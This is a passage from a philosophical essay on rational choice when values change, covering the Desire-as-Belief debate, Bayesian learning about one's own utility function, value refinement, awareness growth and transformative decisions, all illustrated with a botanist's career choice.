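Another way to save the thesis is to prevent A and Å from becoming linked. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) treat each possible world as a pair of all the facts and all the truths about what is good. They suppose that a world's probability is the probability of its facts multiplied by the probability of its truths about value. A is then independent of Å, and stays so after any purely factual news. The botanist's message is partly about value, so it isn't purely factual news. Within these limits, the thesis and Invariance are consistent.

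This construction is unacceptable in Marit's case because it rules out the way she formed her new belief. Her boredom is a fact about how surveying feels to her, and on this construction no fact can change her opinion about what is good.

Bradley and List allow that facts and values may sometimes be linked, and they say that Invariance is no longer plausible when they are. For example, if the wise panel's approval is a sign that Marit's survey is worth doing, she should value the survey more when she learns that the panel has funded it. They conclude that Lewis's proof is valid only in cases where one of its premises is implausible.

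The panel example also suggests a different diagnosis, that the Desire-as-Belief thesis uses the wrong probability. Suppose the probability that the 12 species would be good is 0.4 overall but 0.6 given that she gets the funding and records them. Jeffrey's formula uses probabilities given A, so it already takes the panel's approval into account, and on a scale with fixed end points V(A) is 0.6 before any news arrives. The thesis gives 0.4 because it uses the overall probability. Huw Price proposed the obvious repair in 1989, replacing P(Å) with P(Å | A).

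### Whether "A is good" is a separate proposition

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, keeps Invariance and reaches a similar formula by a different route. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially good that something good happens, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation a desirability of 0. Putting H into the equation for the tautology gives V(T) = P(H). But V(T) also equals V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A). If Marit learns A, the second term vanishes and the first becomes V_A(A), so V_A(A) = P(H | A). By Invariance, V(A) = P(H | A). The thesis also says that V(A) = P(Å), so

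P(Å) = P(H | A).

On this account, the probability that A is good is the probability that something good happens if A is true. It already assumes A, so learning A can't change it, and independence always holds. Campbell thinks Lewis went wrong by treating A and Å as logically independent propositions. If the botanist had told Marit that at least one of A and H was true, the probability of H would have risen from 0.4 to 0.571, but the probability that A is good would have stayed at 0.4.

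This reply runs into another of Lewis's proofs. Suppose there is a proposition Å whose probability equals P(H | A) whatever Marit has learned. If she learned H, then P(H | A) would be 1, and so would the probability of Å. If she learned that H was false, both would be 0. Her present probability for Å must therefore be

1 × P(H) + 0 × P(not H) = P(H).

But then P(H | A) = P(H), so recording species could never make a good outcome more or less likely. Campbell answers that this is not the argument Lewis used against Desire-as-Belief, and that philosophers dispute it. The first point is true, but even if Lewis's own argument fails, that does little to help Desire-as-Belief if this one succeeds.

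Marit could instead stop looking for a separate proposition and keep only V(A) = P(H | A). Her beliefs would still determine her desire. Lewis called a formula of this form "comparatively simple and unproblematic", though he took it to mean that all rational agents desire the same objective good. Campbell's version doesn't require this, because different agents can have different standards for what counts as good.

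### Letting the meaning of "good" change

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's proof but notice that it holds Å fixed. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, the sentence "A is good" can express one proposition before the botanist speaks and another afterwards. Once the botanist has spoken, the first proposition has a probability of 0.571, but the second might have a probability of 0.4, in which case the thesis would still hold.

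Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, because for almost any degree of desire there is some proposition with the same probability. Marit might desire the 12 species to degree 0.4 and think rain tomorrow is 40% likely. The thesis would then be satisfied if "A is good" meant that it will rain tomorrow. Hájek and Pettit reply that some ethical theories give a principled reason for the meaning to vary. According to the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, someone who calls a thing good is saying that they approve of it. Some consequentialists hold that the right act for Marit is the one that maximises expected goodness given her beliefs, so what is right for her depends on what she believes.

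If "good" means "I approve of it", two botanists who disagree about the value of long lists are only reporting their own attitudes, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that people normally assume they are alike in relevant ways, so a difference in attitude is a sign that at least one of them has gone wrong. The same problem arises for Marit, who called the list good at 25 and now says it isn't. If both statements were true when she made them, she has changed her values without discovering a mistake. She could follow Hájek and Pettit and treat the difference as a sign that either her earlier attitude or her present one is wrong, but she would need grounds for deciding which.

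### Desire as expected goodness

None of these repairs is enough if goodness comes in only two degrees. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine sailing with two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard. We are almost certain, say 95%, that saving Ann would be good, so by the simple thesis her rescue has a desirability of 0.95. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable, so it would need a desirability of about 1.9, but no probability can exceed 1. By the same reasoning, with six friends in the water, the probability that saving any given one would be good could be at most one in six.

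"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here, even though utilities normally have no fixed zero point. Suppose it is certainly bad that both friends drown. Then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if we are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving both and saving neither.

The same example is also a counterexample to a simple thesis based on *causal decision theory*, which weighs outcomes by how likely they would be if the agent brought A about. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), had suggested causal decision theory as one way to escape Lewis's argument. Williams considers agents who know all the objective chances and shows that a version of the proof still works under some common formulations of the theory.

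The version that deals best with the example is the *desire-as-expectation thesis*. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept it. It says that a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A),

where Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Suppose Marit thinks that, if she records the 12 species, there is a 0.4 chance that things will be good to degree 10 and a 0.6 chance that they will be good to degree 2. Then she should desire it to degree

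0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2.

If further dull seasons reduced the first chance to 0.1, the total would fall to 2.8. So decision theory allows a change in her beliefs about value to lower her desire by a definite amount. The rule also works for Ann and Bob, because we can be almost certain that saving one is good to degree 5 and that saving both is good to degree 10.

Broome's rule needs an adjustment on Jeffrey's scale, because V(A) moves towards zero as A becomes certain, but learning A doesn't change the probabilities given A. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore let the outcomes that count as good to degree i change as the agent learns. The same adjustment lets them restore a Desire-as-Belief thesis with many degrees of goodness, in which V(A) is the sum of i × P(A is good to degree i). They add that this does not make goodness depend on the agent's opinions, because the ranking of outcomes from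 worse to better can stay the same while the numbers change. Broome's rule doesn't need the adjustment on a scale with a fixed zero point.

Broome's rule also has problems. It connects desire to beliefs about how good the world would be as a whole, but Williams notes that people may think simply believing it good to give some money to charity should motivate someone to give it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, shows that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, so its defenders must reject at least one of those conditions.

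Bradley and Stefánsson prove that the rule follows from Jeffrey's formula, but their proof defines the outcomes that are good to degree i as those with a desirability of i for the agent. If Marit's own desirabilities determine which outcomes count as good, she can't break the rule by wanting the wrong things. The rule constrains her desires only if something else determines which outcomes count as good, such as her beliefs about what is worth having. We can add that requirement to decision theory, but the theory doesn't already include it.

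### Whose good is in question

Lewis thought the Desire-as-Belief thesis would support the view that there are objective truths about value, and some philosophers took his proof as a threat to that view. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the dispute over the thesis isn't between believers in objective value and subjectivists. The formulas include propositions about value, but they don't depend on what makes those propositions true, or even on whether any of them are true. A realist can read Marit's 0.4 as her confidence that the record would be worth having whatever anyone thought of it. A subjectivist can read "good" as "satisfies my considered desires", so that the 0.4 is Marit's confidence that the record would satisfy the desires she would have after thinking carefully.

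The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so if Lewis's proof had succeeded, it would have been just as awkward for the subjectivist. Even a perfectly rational person would have been unable to match her desires to her beliefs about what would satisfy them. A subjectivist could avoid the proof by denying that rational people are ever uncertain about what would satisfy their desires, but Marit's uncertainty about the list seems reasonable.

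Hume's followers can also accept the thesis. It requires rational people to keep their desires in line with their beliefs about the good, and this is compatible with the Humean view that those beliefs and desires are separate states of mind.

### An agent whose objective is fixed by stipulation

If Marit's utility is again just the number of species she records, the survey post, with its even chance of funding, is worth 6 to her whether she thinks it 90% or 4% likely that long lists are good. Her belief can affect her choice only by changing how many species she expects, as it might if the funders came to share her low opinion of lists.

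In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) suggests that people who are uncertain about morality should ask how much they desire an option supposing that a given moral theory is true, not how much value the theory assigns to it. Most people would probably want a long list less if they supposed that long lists are worthless. Marit is unusual because we have stipulated that she would want it exactly as much.

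Broome's rule holds for her if an outcome's degree of goodness just means its number of species. On any other meaning of "good", she is like Häggström's Go program, which can agree that something is better without being motivated to pursue it. The surviving versions of the thesis show that an agent can coherently let such a belief set its desires, but not that an agent with a different objective must do so.

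Suppose instead that Marit's aim had always been to do whatever is good. She pursued the count because she was 90% confident that recording the 12 species would be good to degree 10, and 10% confident that it would be good only to degree 2. She therefore desired the record to degree 9.2. Now that her confidence in the higher value has fallen to 40%, she desires it to degree 5.2. If she expects a year of teaching to be good to degree 6, she should prefer to teach, even though her objective has not changed.

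## Treating the discovery as learning about a fixed but unknown utility function

When Marit lost confidence in the worth of long lists, she came to prefer teaching, but she still aimed to do whatever is good. Economists have a general method for describing people this way. They suppose that a person has a fixed utility function that she doesn't fully know, and that she learns about it from experience.

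In the usual theory, new information can change a person's probabilities but not her utilities. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, think this is why Allais could find choices that fit no fixed utility function. That diagnosis is doubtful, because nobody learns anything about what they value between Allais's first choice and his second. But people sometimes find out how much they care about something by trying it, and a theory that treats utilities as known from the start can't describe this.

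### Marit's two hypotheses

Suppose that Marit is considering two hypotheses about what she ultimately values:

- H1: the species count matters.
- H2: passing on an understanding of plants matters.

She gives H1 a probability of 0.8 and H2 a probability of 0.2. Surveying is worth 10 to her under H1 and 2 under H2, while teaching is worth 2 under H1 and 9 under H2. She also thinks that what matters to her affects how she feels at work. The probability that a day of surveying will leave her feeling flat is 0.3 under H1 and 0.9 under H2.

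After one flat day, Bayes's rule gives

P(H2 | flat) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

| Flat days | Probability of H2 | Expected utility of surveying | Expected utility of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 8.40 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 6.57 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 4.46 | 6.85 |

She keeps surveying after the first flat day and switches to teaching after the second. If p is the probability of H2, the two posts are equally good when

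10(1 − p) + 2p = 2(1 − p) + 9p,

which gives p = 8/15, or about 0.53.

Marit is coherent in continuing work that bores her between the two flat days, because she has taken her boredom into account and found that it isn't yet strong enough evidence for her to stop. She would also be right to change her mind again if a good day followed the two flat ones. A day that doesn't leave her flat has a probability of 0.7 under H1 and 0.1 under H2, so it would lower the probability of H2 to 0.24, and she would return to surveying.

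The second flat day is as strong evidence as the first only if the two are independent given either hypothesis. If she had the same cold on both days, she learns very little from the second.

The starting probabilities matter even more. Each flat day triples the odds of H2 against H1. If Marit had started with a probability of 0.01 for H2, she would have needed five flat days to switch, and if she had started at one in a million, she would have needed thirteen. If she had started at zero, she would never have switched, because tripling odds of zero leaves them at zero. The single-minded maximiser starts at zero because it is certain that only the count matters. Both agents update their beliefs by the same rule, but the rule does not determine their starting probabilities.

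The expected utilities also depend on how the two hypotheses are scaled relative to each other. Under H2, utilities of 2 and 9 express the same preferences as 4 and 18, since the unit is arbitrary. But if Marit had used 4 and 18, teaching would have had an expected utility of 8.86 after one flat day and surveying 7.43, so she would have switched a day earlier. Pettigrew notes that anyone who averages over possible utility functions must first put them on the same scale. Marit therefore has to judge how much would be at stake if H2 were true compared with H1, and her preferences under each hypothesis don't settle this.

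### Trying things out to learn what one values

If Marit had only one choice to make, she could treat the averages of 8.4 and 3.4 as if they were her utilities and take the survey post. Her uncertainty about her utilities matters only if she will choose again later. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe consumers who buy different goods, or different brands of the same good, partly to discover their preferences. They regard this as an investment in information. The more time, money or effort people put in early on, the sooner they find out what they like.

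Suppose that surveying told Marit nothing about what she values, but that one year in a classroom would show her for certain which hypothesis is true. Ten years of surveying have an expected utility of 84. A year of teaching is worth only 3.4 by her present estimate, but for the other nine years she could take whichever post was better. That is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8 a year, so the total is

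3.4 + 9 × 9.8 = 91.6.

She should teach for a year, even though surveying looks much better for that year taken alone.

When Marit was trying to maximise the species count, she turned down an exchange year because it might have left her wanting to teach. She now seeks out a year in the classroom for much the same reason. She used to judge a future change of mind by its effect on the count, but now she expects it to bring her closer to the truth about what she values.

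### What a learner can expect to learn

Pettigrew calls a view of this kind the One True Utility Solution, and the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view, there is a single correct utility function, and a person's own utility for an outcome is the average of the values it might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Blandine, who gave up music for particle physics, changed her preferences because her beliefs about the correct function changed. She used to be confident that it ranks a life in music very high, and now she doubts it.

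The view offers an answer to whether a person should choose by her past, present or future values. Beliefs also change over a lifetime, but nobody worries about which of those to use. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle* explains why. Under this principle, a person's present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each, so her present beliefs already take her future ones into account.

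Marit satisfies this principle. Before her first day of surveying, she thinks there is a 0.42 chance that it will leave her feeling flat, which would raise her credence in H2 to 0.43, and a 0.58 chance that it won't, which would lower it to about 0.03. The weighted average is 0.2, her current credence. Likewise, teaching will be worth 5.0 to her after a flat day and about 2.24 after a better one, and the weighted average is 3.4, its present value. Pettigrew proves a general result of this kind, assuming that the person satisfies the Reflection Principle and that, whichever act she supposes she will perform, learning which utility function is correct would tell her nothing about the state of the world.

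So a learner can expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction. If Marit were sure that a day of surveying would make her think more highly of teaching, she would already have reason to think more highly of it.

This gives her a way to tell learning from other kinds of change. Aneri expects police work to make her value conformity more, but expecting this doesn't make her value it more now, so in her own view the job would not be teaching her anything about conformity. If Marit expects that any teacher, good or bad, comes to love teaching within a year, she likewise shouldn't count her own future love of teaching as something learned. The test shows only how a person regards a change before it happens. Someone who wrongly dismissed a coming change as mere habit would fail to learn from it.

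Pettigrew thinks the One True Utility Solution could handle all his examples, but he rejects it because it requires an extreme and implausible form of objectivism. Marit's calculation doesn't require this, because H1 and H2 could be hypotheses about what she cares about. But she must assume there is already a fact about what she cares about, and that it stays the same while she collects evidence.

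### Refining a goal before acting on it

Marit had both hypotheses in mind from the start. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) instead consider agents who have not yet drawn the distinctions that matter to them. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that there are different ways to divide an orange. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so each can have the part that matters to them.

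The general operation is to take an act A and split it into two more specific acts, using a consideration the agent had not thought of before. Marit might split "take the survey post" into surveying alone and surveying with volunteers. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give these two versions once she has thought about them. Let q be the probability she will then give to the first version, supposing that she takes the post. She doesn't know these numbers yet, but she has expectations about them, and London and Mohseni require that

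U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].

They call this the *refinement reflection principle*. Under it, the value Marit now gives the post should equal the value she expects to give it after closer thought. As with van Fraassen's principle, if she expected to value the post more later, she should value it more already.

Suppose she values the post at 5. She will discover that surveying is worth 8 to her with volunteers and 2 alone, and that the two are equally likely if she takes the post without asking for either. The average is 5, as the principle requires. But now that she has noticed the difference, she can ask for volunteers and get 8.

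London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain from refining one's best option into two parts is positive if the agent thinks the parts might differ in value. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if the numbers differ and both have some weight. So the expected value of the better part is greater than the expected value of the average, which by the reflection principle is the value of the original act.

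Marit could still be disappointed to find that the two versions are worth only 4 and 2. But then the post was worth only 3 on average, so she is better off being able to choose the version worth 4. If her employer instead assigns volunteers by lot, she has learned something about the post but gained no new option.

Thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni add a stopping rule for cases where each refinement involves the same loss and brings a smaller expected gain than the one before. The agent should keep refining as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If successive refinements would bring Marit expected gains of 3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and the time spent on each is a loss of 0.4, she should make three and stop, for an expected net gain of 4.7 − 1.2 = 3.5. If gains don't keep shrinking, the rule can make her stop too early, for example when she has to make several trivial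 distinctions before reaching the one that matters.

Refinement can also help people who can't say how much of one value they would give up for another. Marit might discover a version of the teaching post in which she and her pupils survey the district together, matching the survey post's 12 species a year while keeping teaching's felt value of 9. This version matches each original post in one respect and beats it in the other, so she could choose it without deciding how much felt value a species is worth. London and Mohseni prove only that such a discovery has some chance of happening if the agent's expectations allow for it.

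They conclude that rational choice has two stages: people first refine their values, then maximise. They argue that an agent that immediately maximises its current utility function does worse than one that first works on the values behind it. They compare this to how people who aim directly at pleasure often miss it.

This seems to argue strongly against pursuing a single explicit goal without question, but only for agents who already doubt that the goal is complete. If Marit is certain that the species count is her complete objective, and that she would record 12 species with or without volunteers, then both versions of the post are worth the same to her. Her expected gain from refining is zero, so by the stopping rule she should not spend any time on it. The theorem gives her no reason to doubt that her objective is complete.

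She would gain from the distinction if volunteers helped her find more species. But then she would have learned how to raise the count, not whether the count is what she values. The orange example raises the same question, because the arborist may have wanted the seeds all along and overlooked a way to get them. London and Mohseni argue that refining values differs from gathering information because refinement brings expected gains even in some conflicts where extra information can leave people worse off. This shows that finding a new option differs from learning about the world, but not that the agents in these conflicts have learned anything about their values.

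London and Mohseni also exclude cases where an agent's preferences are transformed. The changes they model come from "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". Their theorem applies to Marit if her commitment to the count was always a rough version of a commitment to understanding plants, but not if the classroom gave her a new commitment.

### Whether values ever really change

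Some theorists would reply that there are no such transformations. Economists usually attribute things like addiction and the power of advertising to changing values. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker set out to explain them while assuming that people have "stable tastes". Pettigrew calls the general idea the Unchanging Utility Solution.

It works well in his ice cream example. On Monday a friend offers to bring him a tub on Friday, either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate. He prefers lemon at the start of the week and chocolate at the end. He should ask for chocolate, and this makes sense even if his values stay the same all week. He always wants the pleasure of eating something delicious, and only the flavour that gives him this pleasure changes. Similarly, someone who cares about purchasing power might prefer £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday because the exchange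 rate has moved.

Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it because he would then eat it. The joke depends on the same point, that his present disgust is no reason to avoid eating broccoli in two months if he will enjoy it then.

This differs from Marit's learning about H1 and H2, because the ice cream eater isn't uncertain about anything. One could describe Marit the same way, as someone who has always wanted absorbing work, which surveying gave her at 25 and teaching gives her now. On that description, she was right both times, but she never wanted the count for its own sake.

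It is harder to say what stays constant for Aneri. Pettigrew suggests that the most natural answer is that she always values getting whatever she prefers at the time. One can then score her whole life by measuring how well what happens at each moment satisfies her preferences at that moment, and adding up the results. He has two objections to this.

One objection concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she will care very much about having written a book and very little about the writing itself. But other writers have told her that this desire fades once the book is finished, so if she writes it, she will never have what she wants at the time she wants it. The method therefore gives the project no score, and any hobby she mildly enjoys would score higher. Yet it seems reasonable to work towards something one values, even if one will value it less after getting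 it. A defender could let Chinara's preferences at each moment count for her whole life, not just for that moment. Pettigrew doesn't object to that version, because it amounts to averaging across her changing preferences, which is the kind of solution he favours.

He also objects that the method makes it too easy to give up one's values. Police work would satisfy the values Aneri would have as an officer slightly better than conservation work satisfies the values she has now. The method therefore requires her to join the police, and it would do so however much her values had to change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to change one's values whenever the new ones would be easier to satisfy.

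The hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described has the same fault. If Marit's one constant value is getting what she prefers at the time, her best option is to take a drug that makes her prefer whatever happens to her. The Unchanging Utility Solution is plausible only when the constant value is something specific, such as the pleasure of eating.

### The fixed point moves up a level

The learning method describes Marit's discovery coherently. The count becomes a hypothesis about her goal. She can act on it, doubt it and drop it while following a single rule, but only because she doesn't revise another goal, which is to do well by whichever hypothesis is true. Her utility function assigns numbers to combinations of a post and a hypothesis, such as surveying when H2 is true, and those numbers stay at 10, 2, 2 and 9 throughout.

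An agent like this has reason to protect that higher function, just as the maximiser protected the count. Suppose the chemist again offers Marit the drug that would make her seek teaching for its own sake. After one flat day she should refuse it, because surveying is worth 6.57 to her and teaching only 5.0, and because the drug would stop her from responding to any further evidence. After two flat days she would prefer teaching anyway, so she wouldn't need the drug.

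Marit can make more of her opinions revisable by adding hypotheses. She assumed that a flat day was three times as likely under H2 as under H1. If she isn't sure of this, she can give probabilities to several possible ratios and learn about those too. But she then needs starting probabilities for the ratios and ways of learning about them, and these are fixed. Beliefs about the weather depend on starting assumptions in the same way, and people still learn about the weather, so this is not a special weakness of learning about values.

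A more serious problem is that the method can misdescribe a person whose values have changed. Suppose Marit had ten absorbing days of surveying in her twenties, when she cared about the count, and has since come to care about teaching. Each absorbing day divided the odds of H2 by seven, so it will take eighteen flat days to cancel those ten. The rule treats her old enthusiasm as evidence against what she values now, when it is only evidence of what she valued then. She could avoid this by giving less weight to older feelings, but then she would be admitting that the quantity she is estimating can change.

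### Hypotheses nobody thought of

The method also fails if the truth was never among the hypotheses. Suppose that working alongside other people is what matters to Marit, and that this has never occurred to her. Surveying alone leaves her flat on nine days out of ten, just as H2 predicts. After ten flat days in a row, she assigns H2 a probability above 0.9999. She gives up surveying to write a botany textbook, which should pass on more understanding of plants than any classroom could, but she writes it alone and is miserable. More evidence made her more confident in H2 only because it was the better of two false hypotheses. De Font-Reaulx's proof that estimates of basic value settle on the truth excludes this case by assuming that the agent's model is well specified.

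If Marit later thinks of the missing hypothesis, H3, she can't come to believe it by Bayes's rule, because H1 and H2 already share all of her probability and H3 starts with none. According to Roussos (2024) in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, orthodox Bayesian theory treats all learning as updating prior beliefs, so it doesn't say how to respond to a completely new possibility. Roussos divides the response into two stages. Marit must first work out how H3 relates to the possibilities she already had in mind, and then decide how probable it is.

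Philosophers call this *awareness growth*. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, distinguish two forms of it using the example of someone deciding whether to rent or buy a flat. At first this person considers only whether the rent will go up. If they then realize that interest rates might rise, they can split each existing possibility in two. This is refinement, and London and Mohseni's agents do the same with their acts. But if they realize that the landlord might sell the flat, this new possibility is incompatible with every one they had considered. This is expansion, and H3 is an example.

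Marit could try to prepare for expansion by setting aside a probability of, say, 0.1 for "something else matters". Some philosophers think a rational agent would always do this. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering every other way the world might be makes sense, because the agent would need some grasp of possibilities she can't articulate. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent suspects she has missed. But Marit would find even this hard to use, because she would have to say how likely a flat day is if something else matters in order to update it, and what surveying would then be worth in order to act on it.

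*Unintended Consequences* offers a way to act on such a suspicion. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) deals with an agent who is learning how actions cause outcomes and suspects that none of her theories is right. She gives a single value, v\*, to a discovery that would make her abandon her current beliefs, and estimates the chance, ξ, that each action will lead to one. The value of an action is then

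ξ × v\* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected value on her current theories).

Suppose Marit applies this after one flat day, with v\* set at 10. She thinks surveying has a 0.05 chance of overturning her ideas about what matters, and teaching has a 0.4 chance. Surveying comes to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 6.57 = 6.74, and teaching to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. She should teach, because she might discover something there that she can't now imagine. But choosing v\* is difficult. She can value a discovery about causes by how much it would help her get what she wants, whereas she has to value a discovery about what is worth wanting by the same standard it would overturn.

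Thinking of a new possibility may also change how she sees the old ones. Under a popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, the ratios between her existing probabilities should stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this holds only when the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the old ones. Suppose it occurs to Marit after her two flat days that she may be anaemic. She thinks there was an even chance of this all along, and that anaemia would make a flat day 90% likely under either hypothesis. The probability of two flat days then rises from 0.09 to 0.45 under H1 and stays at 0.81 under H2. Her probability for H2 falls from 0.69 to 0.31, and she goes back to surveying, although she has had no new experience.

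Schipper (2025) proposes a rule that allows an agent to discard her starting probabilities when she becomes aware of something new. The agent has several sets of starting probabilities and a degree of confidence in each. When she becomes aware of a new possibility, she updates them all and adopts the set she then has most confidence in. Schipper thinks this may suit transformative experiences better than ordinary updating does. It would let Marit abandon her initial 0.8 and 0.2 in one step, but only for another set of probabilities she already had. The fixed element has again moved up a level, and is now the collection of sets she started with.

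Steele and Stefánsson do find one firm requirement on people who expect their awareness to grow, which they call *Preference Awareness Reflection*. If Marit predicts that the only thing that will happen to her before next year is that she will become aware of more possibilities, she should not predict that she will rank the two posts differently by then. If she preferred to survey now but predicted that she would prefer to teach once she had thought of whatever she is missing, she would be willing to pay to commit herself to surveying. She would then be paying to stop herself from acting on a better understanding of her situation.

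Steele and Stefánsson admit that paying to limit one's future choices is sometimes reasonable. A father who remembers the sleepless nights might have a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child. His case differs from Marit's because his future self will remember the nights less clearly or have different values, rather than simply being more aware. They therefore exclude experiences that change a person's fundamental values. They also take an agent's basic ends as given, so applying their principle to hypotheses about what matters is a further step.

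Before Marit can use the principle, she needs to know which kind of experience a year of teaching would be. If it would only show her possibilities she had overlooked, she should give her future opinion full weight now. If it would change what she cares about, the principle doesn't apply, and she can't use her present or future probabilities to decide whose values to choose by.

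## Choosing when the values themselves change

Suppose Marit concludes that, whichever post she takes, over the next few years she will stop caring about the species count and come to care about teaching for its own sake. She isn't mistaken about anything, either now or after the change.

To calculate the expected utility of a post, she has to choose a utility function. The calculation works equally well with her current function, her later one, or a mixture of the two, but the answers differ.

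### Whose values count

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about *big decisions*, which are likely to change the values of the person who makes them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He would currently rather see friends and help at an evening club for disabled adults than raise a child, but he expects that as a parent he would put the child first. He should stay childless if he goes by his current values, but adopt if he goes by the values he would have as a parent.

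The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's core values *transformative*. She argues that people can't know what many of these experiences are like until they have them. A childless person can't imagine being a parent well enough to know how much she would value it.

Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman concerns future values that a person wants to guard against. As Pettigrew retells it, a young socialist who will inherit vast estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should still refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, so Parfit concludes that the older man is, in a morally important sense, no longer the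 person she promised.

Neither always following one's present values nor always following one's later values seems right in every case. The first would keep people from becoming parents unless they already wanted to be, and the second would have required the young nobleman to keep his land. Marit therefore needs another way to decide whose values count.

### Paying twice

Marit could also lose money by always acting on the values she has at the time. Suppose both posts start in October. In March she can have the teaching post for free, but she must pay $200 to secure the survey post. She still cares about the count, so she pays. By September her values have shifted, and she pays another $300 to exchange the survey post for the teaching post. She starts teaching in October, $500 poorer than if she had accepted the teaching post in March.

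Her preferences were consistent on each date, unlike the circular ones that exposed her to a money pump, but they were not consistent over time. In both March and September, she preferred teaching with the $500 to teaching without it, yet her two choices together left her teaching without it.

The economist Robert Strotz studied reversals of this kind in 1955, in people who care less about a benefit the longer they must wait for it. Someone may prefer two blocks of chocolate in 31 days to one block in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day prefer one block now to two tomorrow. Strotz showed that people whose preferences reverse like this will accept some series of offers that leaves them with less than they could have had. The economist Peter Hammond later used the example of a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who won't want to stop after trying it. Many economists,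 and the philosopher Arif Ahmed, conclude that preferences that make such losses possible are irrational.

If Marit foresees the shift, she can avoid the loss through *sophisticated choice*, which means predicting one's later choices and taking them as given. She predicts that even if she pays for the survey post in March, she will pay to switch to the teaching post in September. She therefore accepts the teaching post at once, which saves her $500 but means giving up the post she now prefers.

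She might instead bind herself, as the nobleman did, by paying for a contract that she can't leave. Or she might practise *resolute choice*, adopting the plan that looks best now and keeping to it even after her preferences change. Either method gets her the survey post but keeps her in it when she no longer values the work. Pettigrew objects that a resolute person who once made a plan for her whole life could never act on new values, and he doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

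These methods protect her money, but they don't establish whether her present or later values should count. Her later values prevail under sophisticated choice because she will act on them last. The other two methods favor her present values, since she acts on those first.

Pettigrew denies that people are irrational just because they could end up paying twice. In his example, someone whose friend has spare tickets for two musicals prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon. This person pays for the first ticket and then pays again to swap it for the second, which they could have had for free. Pettigrew agrees that this goes badly, but he argues that choosing an option certain to be worse than another is different from having preferences that would lead to such a choice if someone made the right offers.

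He also points out that no other preferences would serve Marit better in every situation. If she had wanted to teach all along, she would have saved $500. But if the choice in March had been free and final, a constant preference for teaching would have led her to choose the teaching post, which was worse by the values she actually had in March.

A defender of the argument might compare changing preferences with inconsistent beliefs. Someone who is 90% confident that Andi is under 5 feet tall, but only 40% confident that Andi is under 6 feet, will accept a pair of bets that is certain to lose money. There is a further argument that these beliefs are faulty, because some other set of beliefs would do better on average over all the bets this person might face. Pettigrew replies that this argument relies on a single fixed utility function to measure success. When the utility function itself changes,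 no neutral measure can show that different preferences would have done better.

His reply seems right about Marit. The $500 loss shows that her preferences in March conflict with those in September, which we already knew. If she foresees the offers and still pays twice, we can criticise her planning, but that doesn't make it irrational for her to come to care about teaching.

### Looking for a higher authority

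Marit could ask which values she would prefer to have, which is close to an approach Ullmann-Margalit proposed. Pettigrew illustrates it with Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about fun. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, who balances the two well, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. His *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have, gives him a reason to see more of Gail.

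This works less well if the second-order preferences change too. Marit may now prefer to be devoted to the botanical record, and later be glad to be devoted to her pupils. She would then need a third-order preference to choose between her second-order preferences, and that might change as well.

Even if Marit's second-order preferences stay the same, it isn't clear why they should prevail. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C has to change one of these opinions, but could change either. Similarly, if Marit cares about the count and wishes she didn't, she could remove the conflict by giving up the wish. Reflection might reveal that her preferences are circular and help her put them in order. But Pettigrew asks by what standard she could tell that reflection had improved preferences that were already consistent. She may reach different answers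 depending on whether she judges by her old values or her new ones.

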